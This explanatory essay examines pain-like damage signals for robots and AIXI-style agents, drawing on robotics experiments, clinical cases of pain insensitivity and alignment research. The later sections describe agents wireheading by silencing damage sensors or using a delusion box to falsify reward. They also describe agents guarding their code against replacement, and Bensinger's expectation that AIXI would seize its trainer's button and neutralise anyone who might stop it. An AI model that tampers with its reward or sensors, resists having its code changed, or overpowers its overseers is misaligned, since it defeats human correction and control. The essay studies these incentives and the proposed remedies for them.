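| Light pain | Retracts smoothly, then returns once the contact is over |
| Moderate pain | Retracts faster and further before returning |
| Severe pain | Abandons the task and goes passive until a person helps |

For the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a BioTac sensor, which measures pressure and temperature, on the end of a KUKA arm and pressed the sensor with a finger. The arm pulled back farther under moderate pain than under light pain, and repeated pokes made it stiffer. When the sensor touched a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, every joint moved by 5 degrees and the arm waited 4 seconds before recovering. The arm reacted as designed, but Kuehn and Haddadin didn't measure how much damage the reactions prevented.

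Babayeva and colleagues covered a whole robot arm with ten pressure pads and converted each reading into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is 0 below 6 hectopascals, reaches 0.35 at 12 and stays at 1 from 20 upwards. They found these thresholds by trial and warn that the values suit only their own robot and skin. Thresholds like these are the sort of prior knowledge that an animal inherits. They asked 15 people how natural and safe the arm's withdrawals seemed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pads protect the arm.

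Newer skins can also detect injuries. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced one that senses both painful pressure and damage to itself. According to *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, it can resolve forces of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. The skin emits electrical pulses. Electronics For You (2026) reports that these stop if something cuts the skin, which reveals the injury and its location. An engineer can then replace the damaged magnetic patch. The science writer Ryan Whalen notes that the main weakness is that several contacts at once can confuse the system.

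A separate injury signal would let the designer of a damage penalty penalise cuts but not handshakes. Because the skin indicates injury by stopping its signal, a broken wire would look like damage rather than good health, which matters if the agent might disable its own sensors.

### Reflexes and penalties

These robots protect themselves by reflex, and none of them feeds its pain signal into a reward. A reflex changes the motor commands during contact. In the Hong Kong skin, for example, a force above the threshold sends a high-voltage signal straight to the motors, bypassing the central processor. A penalty instead changes a number that a planner uses to compare future actions.

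Suppose AIXI controlled Kuehn and Haddadin's arm, with the reflex but no penalty. It orders the hand to grasp a hot cup, and the arm draws back. AIXI would treat this as another fact about its environment, that the controls behave differently near hot cups. It would have a reason to avoid the cup only if the interruption reduced its reward. If it makes ten decisions a second and receives a reward of 0.5 for each, it loses 20 during a 4-second interruption. If it were receiving no reward, it would lose nothing and could keep reaching for the cup.

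A reflex works fast and on the first contact, before the agent has learned anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of this speed in *ReflexArc*, using a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The neural network that controls the robot's movements updates 50 times a second, so up to 20 milliseconds can pass between a touch and the next update. Their reflex bypasses the network and reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds. They had the robot swing its arm down onto a box, once with the reflex and once with the same reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds. Compared with the delayed reflex, the fast one reduced the first peak of force from 21.6 to 14.3 newtons and the total impulse (force added up over time) by more than half.

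The network worked against the reflex because it had learned to correct any deviation from a planned movement, including an arm pulling away from a box. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the reflex from the joint positions the network observed and added it back to the commands the network sent out. During training, they also penalised the network for responding differently from how it would have responded without the reflex. The struck part stayed an average of 11.1 centimetres away from the obstacle with these measures and 6.7 centimetres without them.

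They used rewards to train what the robot does after the reflex. In simulation, the network earned extra reward when the struck part retreated and when the whole robot then moved away from the obstacle. Without training for this longer retreat, the reflex still pulled the struck part back and made the collision gentler, but the robot hit the same obstacle again in 88% of trials. With the training, it did so in 59%. The network doesn't search through possible futures as AIXI does, and the robot has skin only on the parts that collide most often, so contacts elsewhere trigger no protection.

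A quick reflex or a sensor that reacts on contact would help little against an anvil, because an anvil that has fallen one metre is moving at about 4.4 metres per second, while the struck parts of the humanoid withdrew at about 1 metre per second. The agent has to plan to avoid pulling the lever, and a penalty can make it do so if it has learned from lighter knocks what to expect.

### Penalties that cancel out

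An agent can take a penalty into account when planning and still make the same choice. This follows from a result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a trainer shapes the agent's reward by rewarding each move away from a volcano's rim. If the trainer gives 1 point for every step away and deducts nothing for a step closer, the agent can collect points indefinitely by walking back and forth.

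Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaping schemes to extra rewards that lack a particular form. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. To build a safe shaping reward, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

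$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. In effect, the agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. If the potential is the distance from the volcano's rim and γ is 1, the agent gains 1 point for a step away and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains nothing overall by walking back and forth.

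Along any path, terms in the extra rewards cancel in pairs. The first step contributes −Φ(*s*₀) + γΦ(*s*₁), and the second, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(*s*₁) + γ²Φ(*s*₂). If the path ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. This amount is the same for every plan that starts from *s*₀, so the best plan stays the same. A learner that improves by trial and error may find it sooner because the extra rewards arrive early.

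In a simple example, a robot delivers a parcel in a world with three states: the door where it starts (A), the spot beneath a hanging anvil (B), and the far side of the room, where the job ends (C). It can walk round the wall from A to C and earn 6, or go through B and earn nothing on the first step and 8 on the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the route through B is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot goes under the anvil.

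The engineers try two ways of making B unpleasant. The first is a flat penalty of 2 for entering B. The second is a shaping reward, with a potential of −2 at B and 0 at A and C. With shaping, entering B subtracts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the reward, but leaving it for C adds 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting.

| Route | Task reward only | With flat penalty | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, round the wall | 6 | 6 | 6 |
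| A to B to C, under the anvil | 7.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The flat penalty makes the robot go around the wall, as would any flat penalty above 1.2. The shaping reward has no effect on the route, whatever the potential at B, because the refund changes with the potential.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. This is a reason to use potentials when the designer only wants to speed up learning, but getting the agent to stop preferring the route under the anvil requires a penalty that can change the best policy.

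Nobody seems to have applied the theorem to AIXI, so what follows is an inference. AIXI's environments can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the whole history must serve as the state. AIXI as written above also adds its rewards without discounting and stops at its horizon. If the potential is 0 at the horizon, the shaping rewards change the value of every plan by the same amount, so AIXI chooses the same action as before. In the earlier lever example, pulling would still beat waiting by 2.4 to 2. The anvil would wreck the computer before the refund came, but AIXI still counts the refund because it expects percepts right up to its horizon.

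AIXI also treats rewards as evidence, which creates one exception. If a fall in reward reveals an anvil that the cameras missed, AIXI's predictions change, and its choice may change too, even though later reward cancels the fall.

Engineers could build a penalty of this kind by accident. Suppose a circuit subtracts 5 from the agent's reward when its skin tears and adds 5 when a technician replaces the patch. The potential is then minus the amount of unrepaired damage. An agent that expects a repair before its horizon will expect the tear to leave its total reward unchanged, apart from any work it misses. If the circuit instead subtracts 1 at every step until the repair and adds nothing back, a tear that lasts 30 steps lowers the total by 30. AIXI would then avoid the tear unless taking the risk gained it more than 30 in other reward.

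## People who feel no pain

Engineers copied the idea of a damage signal from animals, and part of the argument about AIXI depends on what pain does for people. According to Wyeth, Hutter claims that people used to hold a dualistic outlook, believing that their minds were immaterial souls, and mostly got along fine.

The commenter who reminded Wyeth that humans also feel pain still doubted that dualism had been harmless. According to the commenter, some early Christians noticed that baptism erased all past sins and that a person could then die before committing a new one, so the Church had to declare suicide a sin. Wyeth replied that AIXI doesn't believe in heaven.

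Another commenter said that anyone who cites humans as proof that the anvil problem can be solved without a built-in pain signal must first show that humans solved it without pain. The commenter thought the evidence was against this. People who feel no pain may poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, jump off a roof to impress friends, or walk on a damaged foot until the sores turn septic. Wyeth said that neither he nor Hutter had meant to make that argument, and he agreed that some kind of pain signal would be wise. But he expected a sufficiently intelligent agent that cared only about its goal to protect itself without one, once it knew enough about the world.

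### Injuries and deaths

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a group of rare disorders in which people can't feel pain from birth. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (2016) describes five people with one genetic form of it. All five had injured themselves many times in unusual ways. Three had lost the tip of the tongue through self-injury in childhood, and three had broken bones in their arms and legs. Four of the five had the same mutation, so they may be more alike than other patients would be.

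Reports on single patients describe similar damage. *Recurrent Osteomyelitis in a Paediatric Patient with a Novel NTRK1 Mutation* (2025) describes a three-year-old girl in Latvia who had repeated fractures and several operations before a council of surgeons and radiologists recommended amputation. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 37-year-old woman who had broken bones in her legs several times and whose latest fracture led to a hip replacement.

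The figures on early death are harder to interpret because people with congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA) also can't sweat properly. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites earlier estimates that nearly 20% of children with CIPA died before the age of three, but the fatal danger it describes is fever, which can rise quickly in a child who can't cool down by sweating. The 20% therefore isn't a death rate for painless injuries.

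Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected. The same paper estimates one case of CIPA per 125 million people, which would be about 65 people worldwide, although doctors have documented nearly 300 cases. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* (2011) estimates one in 25,000, which would be more than 300,000 people. These estimates are too far apart for us to work out what share of people with the condition suffer serious injuries. Surgical case reports also overrepresent bad outcomes, since people who avoid serious injury have less reason to see a surgeon.

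### Age, understanding and supervision

Older patients are better evidence about self-models than a baby who bites its own fingers, because a baby doesn't know much about its body. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* (2021) follows one man from infancy to the age of 42. He bit his fingers at the age of one, and at ten he repeatedly broke bones and burned himself without knowing it. When he took up smoking, he often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes. He could tell hot from cold, and he surely knew that cigarettes burn and that the fingers were his, but he lacked a signal that would make him move his hand in time.

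Some forms of congenital insensitivity to pain also affect intelligence, but that doesn't explain all the injuries. Akhaddar and Malih (2014), in *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had lost a toe and part of a finger. Paul, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Syndrome With Hidrosis in a 17-Year-Old Female*, describe a patient who probably had a form that leaves cognition intact. She had a chronic foot ulcer, and surgeons had to amputate an infected finger.

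*Charcot spinal arthropathy* (2025) describes another patient, a man who often jumped from very high places because he couldn't feel pain. By the age of 42 he had repeatedly broken bones in his legs, lost his left leg below the knee and suffered serious spinal injuries. (He was in "immense pain" during the hospital stay that followed, so his insensitivity may not have been complete.) Unlike the smoker, he must have known what he was doing, but the prospect of a long fall didn't put him off.

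Parents and doctors can supply some of the missing caution. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management* credits earlier diagnosis, close surveillance and better care with a considerable improvement in outcomes for children with CIPA, though this is a clinical impression and the effect of each was not measured. *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion* (2023) describes a girl with CIPA for whom supervision failed. At about three, she could neither feel her fractures nor say much about them. Her family didn't realise how strictly they had to keep the limb still, so the bones healed slowly and she had more fractures. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (2023) notes that a child who can't feel a wound may add new ones while the first is healing, which makes such children very difficult to look after.

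*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (Gwern, 2018) describes some milder cases. The Marsili family have a mutation that makes them feel pain only briefly. They break bones and get scars but avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework and put off treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late. If these cases are typical, even a weak or brief pain signal prevents a lot of harm.

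Many of these patients reach middle age, so knowledge, habit and medical care must replace part of what pain does. An adult can remember that stoves are hot and can check for cuts at the end of the day. Reasoning helps less with damage that builds up from ordinary movement. The smoker's joints began to fail in his thirties from small injuries he never felt. Gwern notes that even lying in bed damages the body, as bed sores show. People with normal sensation shift their weight before the damage becomes serious, usually without thinking, and nobody could plan every such movement in advance.

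The case reports show that people who feel no pain can injure themselves badly even when they understand their bodies, but not that a careful adult among them would drop an anvil on their own head. An anvil is an easier danger to avoid, because it is large and visible and an adult can work out beforehand what it would do. The reports therefore support Wyeth's critics less than the number of injuries suggests.

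### Brand's artificial pain

Leprosy can destroy the nerves that carry pain, and patients then injure themselves in much the same way as people born unable to feel it. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build leprosy patients a substitute for pain. Gwern recounts the attempt, drawing on Brand's book *The Gift of Pain*.

The devices were computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure in real time and warned the wearer when an activity threatened to cause an injury. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits, while the injury was still in the future. The developers then added electric shocks, but patients switched them off when they wanted to do something dangerous and switched them on again afterwards. Brand regarded this behaviour as the ultimate reason the project failed.

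An invented example shows how the two versions differ. Suppose finishing a job is worth 5 units to the wearer, and the grip it requires has a one in ten chance of causing an ulcer that will do 100 units of harm over the following months. The expected harm is 10, more than the job is worth, so the wearer should stop. But people often give too little weight to later harm. A wearer who gives it a quarter of its proper weight counts it as only 2.5 and carries on. A shock that feels as bad as losing 4 units raises the total to 6.5, so the wearer stops, unless they can switch the shock off.

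The patients must have understood the device fairly well, since they knew when it was going to shock them. They also turned it back on, which suggests that they still wanted its protection except when it got in the way. More information about their hands would not have stopped them from turning it off.

People can act despite ordinary pain, but they can't dismiss it. Gwern's examples are going to the gym, having a vaccination and, in an extreme case, sawing off a trapped hand to stay alive. In each case the person accepts the pain for something worth more, whereas Brand's patients could get the benefit without feeling the pain.

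Gwern explains the difference by comparing pain to bankruptcy. Managers can run a company on whatever plans and internal measures they like, but if the plans are bad enough, the money runs out. Pain similarly keeps testing a person's plans against the state of the body. The essay contrasts this with an imaginary mind proposed by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella. If this mind decides that it should run across hot sand to reach water, the running feels good because it is the right thing to do. Gwern points out that the plan could be wrong, perhaps because the sand is hotter than expected or the water isn't there. The mind would then have nothing to make it stop, because it enjoys carrying out its plan.

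### Feeling pain without minding it

Brand's first gloves signaled damage to patients without making it unpleasant. Similarly, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't troubled by it, and according to Gwern they maim and even kill themselves. Morphine sometimes has a comparable effect. Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that patients given morphine after a pain has started often report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it.

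Conversely, a person can find a stimulus unpleasant without recognizing it as pain. After a stroke, one German patient could no longer feel heat normally on one side of his body. When doctors applied enough heat to a single spot on his arm, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling. He located it in the arm as a whole and rejected descriptions such as "burning" or "slight pain".

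| Case | Reports pain | Minds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injury | Yes | Yes |
| Congenital insensitivity | No | No |
| Pain asymbolia, or morphine after the pain has begun | Yes | No |
| The stroke patient | No | Yes |

AIXI's percepts similarly divide into observations and rewards. If engineers connect a damage sensor only to the observations, AIXI is roughly like someone with asymbolia. It can know exactly where the damage is, but this will affect its choices only if it predicts a lower reward later. If they connect the sensor only to the reward, AIXI is more like the stroke patient, who felt that something was wrong but couldn't say exactly where.

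Lesch–Nyhan syndrome shows that feeling pain doesn't always stop people from injuring themselves. People with this inherited disorder compulsively bite their lips and fingers. Gwern tentatively groups it with asymbolia, but the usual medical view is that these patients feel the pain and can't stop themselves. AIXI has no counterpart to this compulsion, because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

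### Where AIXI differs from these patients

Nearly all the older patients know that they have bodies and that bodies can be destroyed. But accurate beliefs about oneself are not enough for self-protection, since Brand's gloves did not work with warnings alone. A designer who gave an agent a perfect model of its own hardware would still have to make sure the agent cared about damage, noticed it in time and gave future losses their proper weight.

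AIXI already does some of this better than people. It doesn't overlook observations, and the version in Hutter's formula gives a distant reward the same weight as one on the next step. If the injury in the glove example lowered its later reward, and its horizon was long enough to include that loss, it would weigh the full expected loss of 10 against the gain of 5 and stop without any shock. It also has no drive to explore for its own sake, whereas *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many patients' wounds largely to curiosity.

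Gwern also argues that people need pain as a signal they can't override because they plan and reason too poorly and have too much to learn in one lifetime. If so, an ideal reasoner should need pain less than we do. This supports Wyeth's view in the case of arms and cameras, because AIXI can learn what it loses when they break.

A person on a roof may take the risk of dying too lightly, but knows that dying would end everything else they want. AIXI's calculation includes no such loss from the destruction of its processor, unless a program to which it gives substantial weight predicts one. Neither better reasoning from the same programs nor greater patience would add that loss. Wyeth proposes that engineers interfere with the hardware in small ways, so that the agent has evidence of what a larger interference would do.

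Bensinger pointed out that no living person has experienced death, yet we predict and avoid it, partly by watching other agents and applying what we see to ourselves. An adult who has never felt pain can do this as well as anyone. If an AIXI watches an anvil crush an identical machine, its own percepts continue, and it can learn that such machines stop moving when anvils hit them. But no program in its hypothesis class represents it as one of those machines.

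This difference also weakens Hutter's argument from history. People who believed in souls could see that a blow to the head stunned them and that wine clouded their thinking. Bensinger compares AIXI with believers who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but think that complete destruction sets it free. Even those believers mostly expected death to end their control over their arms and legs, whereas AIXI may expect to keep moving the robot's arm after the anvil has destroyed the computer.

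## An agent that can silence its own pain signal

Brand's patients switched off their shocks when the shocks interfered with what they wanted to do. A robot running AIXI may be able to do something similar, because a damage penalty reaches the agent through physical parts that the robot can act on like anything else within reach.

### What the agent gains

Suppose the robot's work scrapes its skin, so that it expects to lose 0.2 per step to the damage penalty, or 200 over a horizon of 1,000 steps. Suppose also that a single act would stop the signal for good but lose it 10 in task reward. The agent would expect to end up 190 better off by doing this, even though its skin would keep tearing. It would do it even if it thought the act had only a 6% chance of working, since 6% of 200 is 12, which is still more than 10.

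Doubling the penalty would raise the agent's gain from silencing it to 390. The agent can also avoid the penalty by working carefully enough to prevent the damage. If it lost 0.03 of task reward per step by being careful, it would lose 30 over the horizon. It would lose only 10 by silencing the signal, so it would still do that however large the penalty was. If it lost only 5 in total by being careful, it would be careful and leave the sensor alone. So the engineers have to increase the loss from tampering or reduce the loss from being careful. A skin that signals injury when it stops transmitting, like the one from Hong Kong, helps a little, because the agent would gain nothing by silencing it and would have to fake a healthy signal.

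This behaviour is usually called wireheading. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the name to an experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. A robot that blocks a sensor is therefore wireheading, but one that does its rough work using an elbow that has no sensors is exploiting a gap in the measurements. If the robot has a human trainer, the equivalent of blocking the sensor is taking over the trainer's button. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger expects AIXI to work out eventually that its best policy is to seize the button and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

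Dai's account of AIXI suggests an asymmetry, though this is an inference and not a published result. AIXI can predict that its pain will stop, because its programs predict percepts and the end of pain is a change in percepts, but it can't predict in the same way that its thinking will stop. Suppose the act that silences the signal has a 50% chance of wrecking the processor, and that the task gives a reward of 0.5 a step, or 500 over the horizon. If the agent puts up with the pain, it gets 500 − 200 = 300. If it silences the signal, it gets 490 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 245. But AIXI counts the full 490 unless a program with substantial weight predicts the loss, so it silences the signal. Without the penalty, it would have had no reason to touch that part of its hardware.

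### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a program *d* for the box. The world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives

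$$o = d(o^e)$$

The box initially passes every input through unchanged. The agent can use it to replace its inputs with anything it likes, so it could also block a pain signal.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but value different things:

| Agent | What it values | Which steps count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | All steps up to its horizon, equally | Yes |
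| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, once | Each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | All steps up to its horizon, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | One step in the distant future | Not consistently |

Once the reinforcement learner, of which AIXI is a special case, is sufficiently confident that the box exists, it sets its reward to the maximum of 1 and leaves it there. If it averages a reward of *r̄* without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box's existence passes 1/(2 − *r̄*), which is two thirds for an average of 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

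The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it has the box display the shortest sequence that counts as success. Suppose the display takes 3 steps and actually achieving the goal takes 10. If the value of success halves with each step, the 7 extra steps make actually achieving the goal worth 1/128 as much, so the agent prefers the box as soon as it gives the box a probability above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent has the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, because the real world would keep surprising it and each surprise would lower its utility.

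Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to observe the world beyond the box. It seeks observations that eliminate as many of its hypotheses as possible, and it can't learn anything about that world from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They compare the reinforcement learner's behaviour with human drug use, but point out that the agent can falsify its reward and still see everything else clearly, because the reward is only one part of its observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them.

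Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments aren't complete proofs, but notes that they don't depend on how the agent assigns probabilities to its observations. Changing AIXI's prior would therefore not fix the problem.

### When the agent's code is part of the world

So far these agents are immortal and risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's program inside the environment, which can read it and rewrite it. At each step the environment returns an observation and also the program that will choose the next action. This changes how the agent values an action *a* after a history *h*:

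$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v(h', c(h'))\,\big]$$

Here *ρ* is the probability of each observation, *h*′ is the history with the new action and observation added, *u* is its utility and *w* is the weight of that step. The important term is *c*(*h*′), the action that the returned program *c* would choose. AIXI's formula assumes the best action, but this one uses the program's actual choice, which may be a bad one if the program is damaged.

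Ring and Orseau describe a simple case in which the environment can leave the reinforcement learner alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that takes the same useless action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. An intact agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, immediate replacement would reduce its total reward by about 1,000, so a 1% risk of it reduces the expected total by about 10. The agent avoids such risks because a simpleton wouldn't keep the box set to 1.

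In this case the agent receives its full reward exactly when its code is intact. It therefore behaves just like a fifth agent, the survival agent, which values only keeping its original code. This equivalence holds for agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. Because the reinforcement learner falsifies only the reward, it can still watch for threats.

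The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box, or it might pursue its goal without the box. A prediction-seeking agent also needs its code intact, but it can't look out for danger without exposing itself to surprises. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code because it has to be intelligent to learn, but it can't become a pure survival agent, since an agent that merely stays safe may learn nothing.

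A survival goal can also make an agent too timid. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the environment later became harmless.

The reinforcement learner in this model guards its code so that it can keep overwriting its reward, including any damage penalty. Pain therefore plays no part in this protection, and the agent would look after its arms and cameras only as far as they helped it keep control of its reward. The model is also still partly Cartesian, because an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the agent's program. The agent can foresee that something will alter its code, but not that something will destroy the machine that runs it. Orseau and Ring later removed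 this restriction in their work on space-time embedded intelligence.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general intelligence. Hibbard finds this agent's aims too specialised, because designers want agents that do many other things. For example, a robot built to rescue climbers has to value the climbers.

### Valuing the world instead of the signal

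An agent that valued intact skin would have no reason to silence a sensor that reports torn skin. The LessWrong contributor jimrandomh proposed this kind of change in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, writing that anyone who defines an agent's utility over a sensory channel has "already lost". jimrandomh argued that if the utility function applied to the agent's model of the world instead, the agent could find itself in that model and the problem of self-modelling would vanish.

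Others in the discussion doubted that anyone could build such an agent. One asked how its utility could correspond to the world when it has direct access only to its perceptions. Another didn't know how to begin writing a utility function that gives a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine.

Hibbard had already proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the model. He compares this with his feelings about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than about seeing them. A film on television shows him false images, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his view of the real world.

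His main example is a tiny world with three switches that normally repeat a pattern of seven configurations. One switch goes wrong at random 1% of the time. The agent can see two of the switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also override what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

Hibbard proves that this agent won't use the box once it has learned the correct model. Its score depends on the hidden switch, so false images would earn it nothing, and it needs true images to track the switch. His equations imply that an agent that keeps watching guesses correctly every time. After one step of false images it is right 99% of the time, and after a hundred steps about 66%.

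This gives the agent a reason to protect its senses, but only while it cannot fully predict the world. Hibbard notes that if the switches never went wrong, an agent that had learned the pattern could predict it forever and would lose nothing by blinding itself. Injuries to a robot are much less predictable, so an agent that valued its skin would have good reason to keep its damage sensors working.

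Alex Mennen adapted AIXI along similar lines in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. An earlier proposal, *Universal agents and utility functions*, by a contributor called Anja, had replaced the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole history of actions and observations. Such a utility could penalise actions that look like wireheading, but Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in the description of those actions. He moved the utility inside the sum over programs instead:

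$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The new term *u*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) assigns a value to everything that happens when the agent takes those actions in the world that program *q* computes, whether or not the agent can observe it. Suppose *u* deducts 0.2 for every step on which the robot's skin is torn. In the earlier example, silencing the sensor would leave the skin torn, so the agent would still lose 200 and would lose another 10 by tampering.

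Mennen says there is "no danger" of this agent wireheading. That is true only if *u* correctly identifies the skin in every program the agent considers plausible, and those programs may represent matter in very different ways. Hibbard acknowledges the same difficulty. His designers would write specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent would look for a match in the model it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He therefore restricts his claim to agents whose designers know something about the environment in advance.

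A utility function of this kind could also protect the processor. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested multiplying the utility by zero if a certain computer stopped working. The reader expected the agent to behave as if it had a dangerously strong fear of death, without understanding what death is. Another reader replied that the agent probably wouldn't drop an anvil on its head, but wouldn't improve itself either.

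But jimrandomh was too optimistic about the self-modelling problem. Mennen's formula, like AIXI's, treats actions as free choices and maximizes over them at every step up to the horizon, so the agent would protect its processor but still expect to be able to act after the processor was gone.

### Editing the camera

Bensinger raised a different doubt about Cartesian agents that value the world. He agreed that someone could build one that wants real paperclips and not just the experience of seeing them, but he wasn't sure that it would recognise a change to its camera as a change to its own input. It might think that altering this small piece of hardware had created billions of paperclips, and so wirehead by mistake.

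Hibbard's example suggests that an agent can learn to avoid this mistake. When his agent overrides its view of the switches and later stops, the pattern has usually advanced as far as it would have without the override. The simplest explanation is that the switches kept moving while the agent couldn't see them. An agent with a camera could learn the same from a dirty lens or a second camera. It wouldn't need to know anything about its own processor, because its model treats both the camera and the paperclips as part of the environment.

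The harder part is connecting the utility function to the right thing in the agent's model. If designers specify paperclips with photographs, the closest match in the model might be an image in the camera's memory, and editing that image would produce more of what the agent values. A specification of "undamaged skin" could likewise match the sensor's reading instead of the skin. The agent would then silence the sensor even though its model of the robot was accurate.

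*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a related problem in which an agent that learns its values from people could change those people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes that the agent judge outcomes by the values people held earlier, so that it gains nothing by changing their values.

### Removing the incentive

Hutter himself worked on a way to keep the reward signal while removing the temptation to falsify it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This isn't enough on its own, since they show that an agent that simply maximises the utility it expects to infer chooses the same actions as an ordinary reinforcement learner. They therefore forbid some actions by comparing two of the agent's beliefs. *B* is the probability that it will receive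 a reward *r* in a state *s*, and *C* is the probability that *r* is what the state deserves. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. Suppose the agent believes that torn skin deserves a penalty with probability 0.9. If it blocked the sensor, it would expect a penalty with probability 0, so the two beliefs would disagree and the action would be off limits. The designers don't have to list the forms that tampering might take.

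Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule chooses by the expected utility of the resulting state, not by the reward it will see. Their analysis covers a single action and a single reward, and assumes the two beliefs agree whenever the sensors work properly. They leave open how to give the agent beliefs that reliably meet this condition.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna on when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward. One design that can remove this incentive has the agent judge futures by its current reward function. If the agent considers deleting the rule that subtracts 0.2 from its reward for torn skin, it judges the result by that rule and sees no benefit. But the rule may apply to the sensor's reading rather than to the skin itself. The agent could then block the sensor, which leaves the rule unchanged but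 gives it a false input. Judging by the current rule would not, on its own, stop the agent from silencing its pain this way.

Another approach limits how much of the future the agent counts. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that maximises only the reward for its current episode and can't affect the outside world until the episode is over. By then it has received all its rewards, so it gains nothing by hijacking them from outside. In the scraped-skin example, a horizon of 40 steps would reduce the expected penalty to 8, so the agent wouldn't give up 10 to avoid it. However, an agent with such a short horizon would have little reason to avoid damage that hurts its performance later.

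The most recent result concerns signals with a limit on how much the agent can gain from them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in small grid puzzles three artificial needs, which grow over time and which certain events relieve. Write *D* for the sum of the squares of the needs. At each step the agent receives the fall in *D*,

$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

so over an episode most of the terms cancel, as they do in the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell. Each need starts at 0.5, which makes *D* 0.75 at the start, and Metoyer proves that no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this signal. Even an action that resets all the needs to zero can't break the limit.

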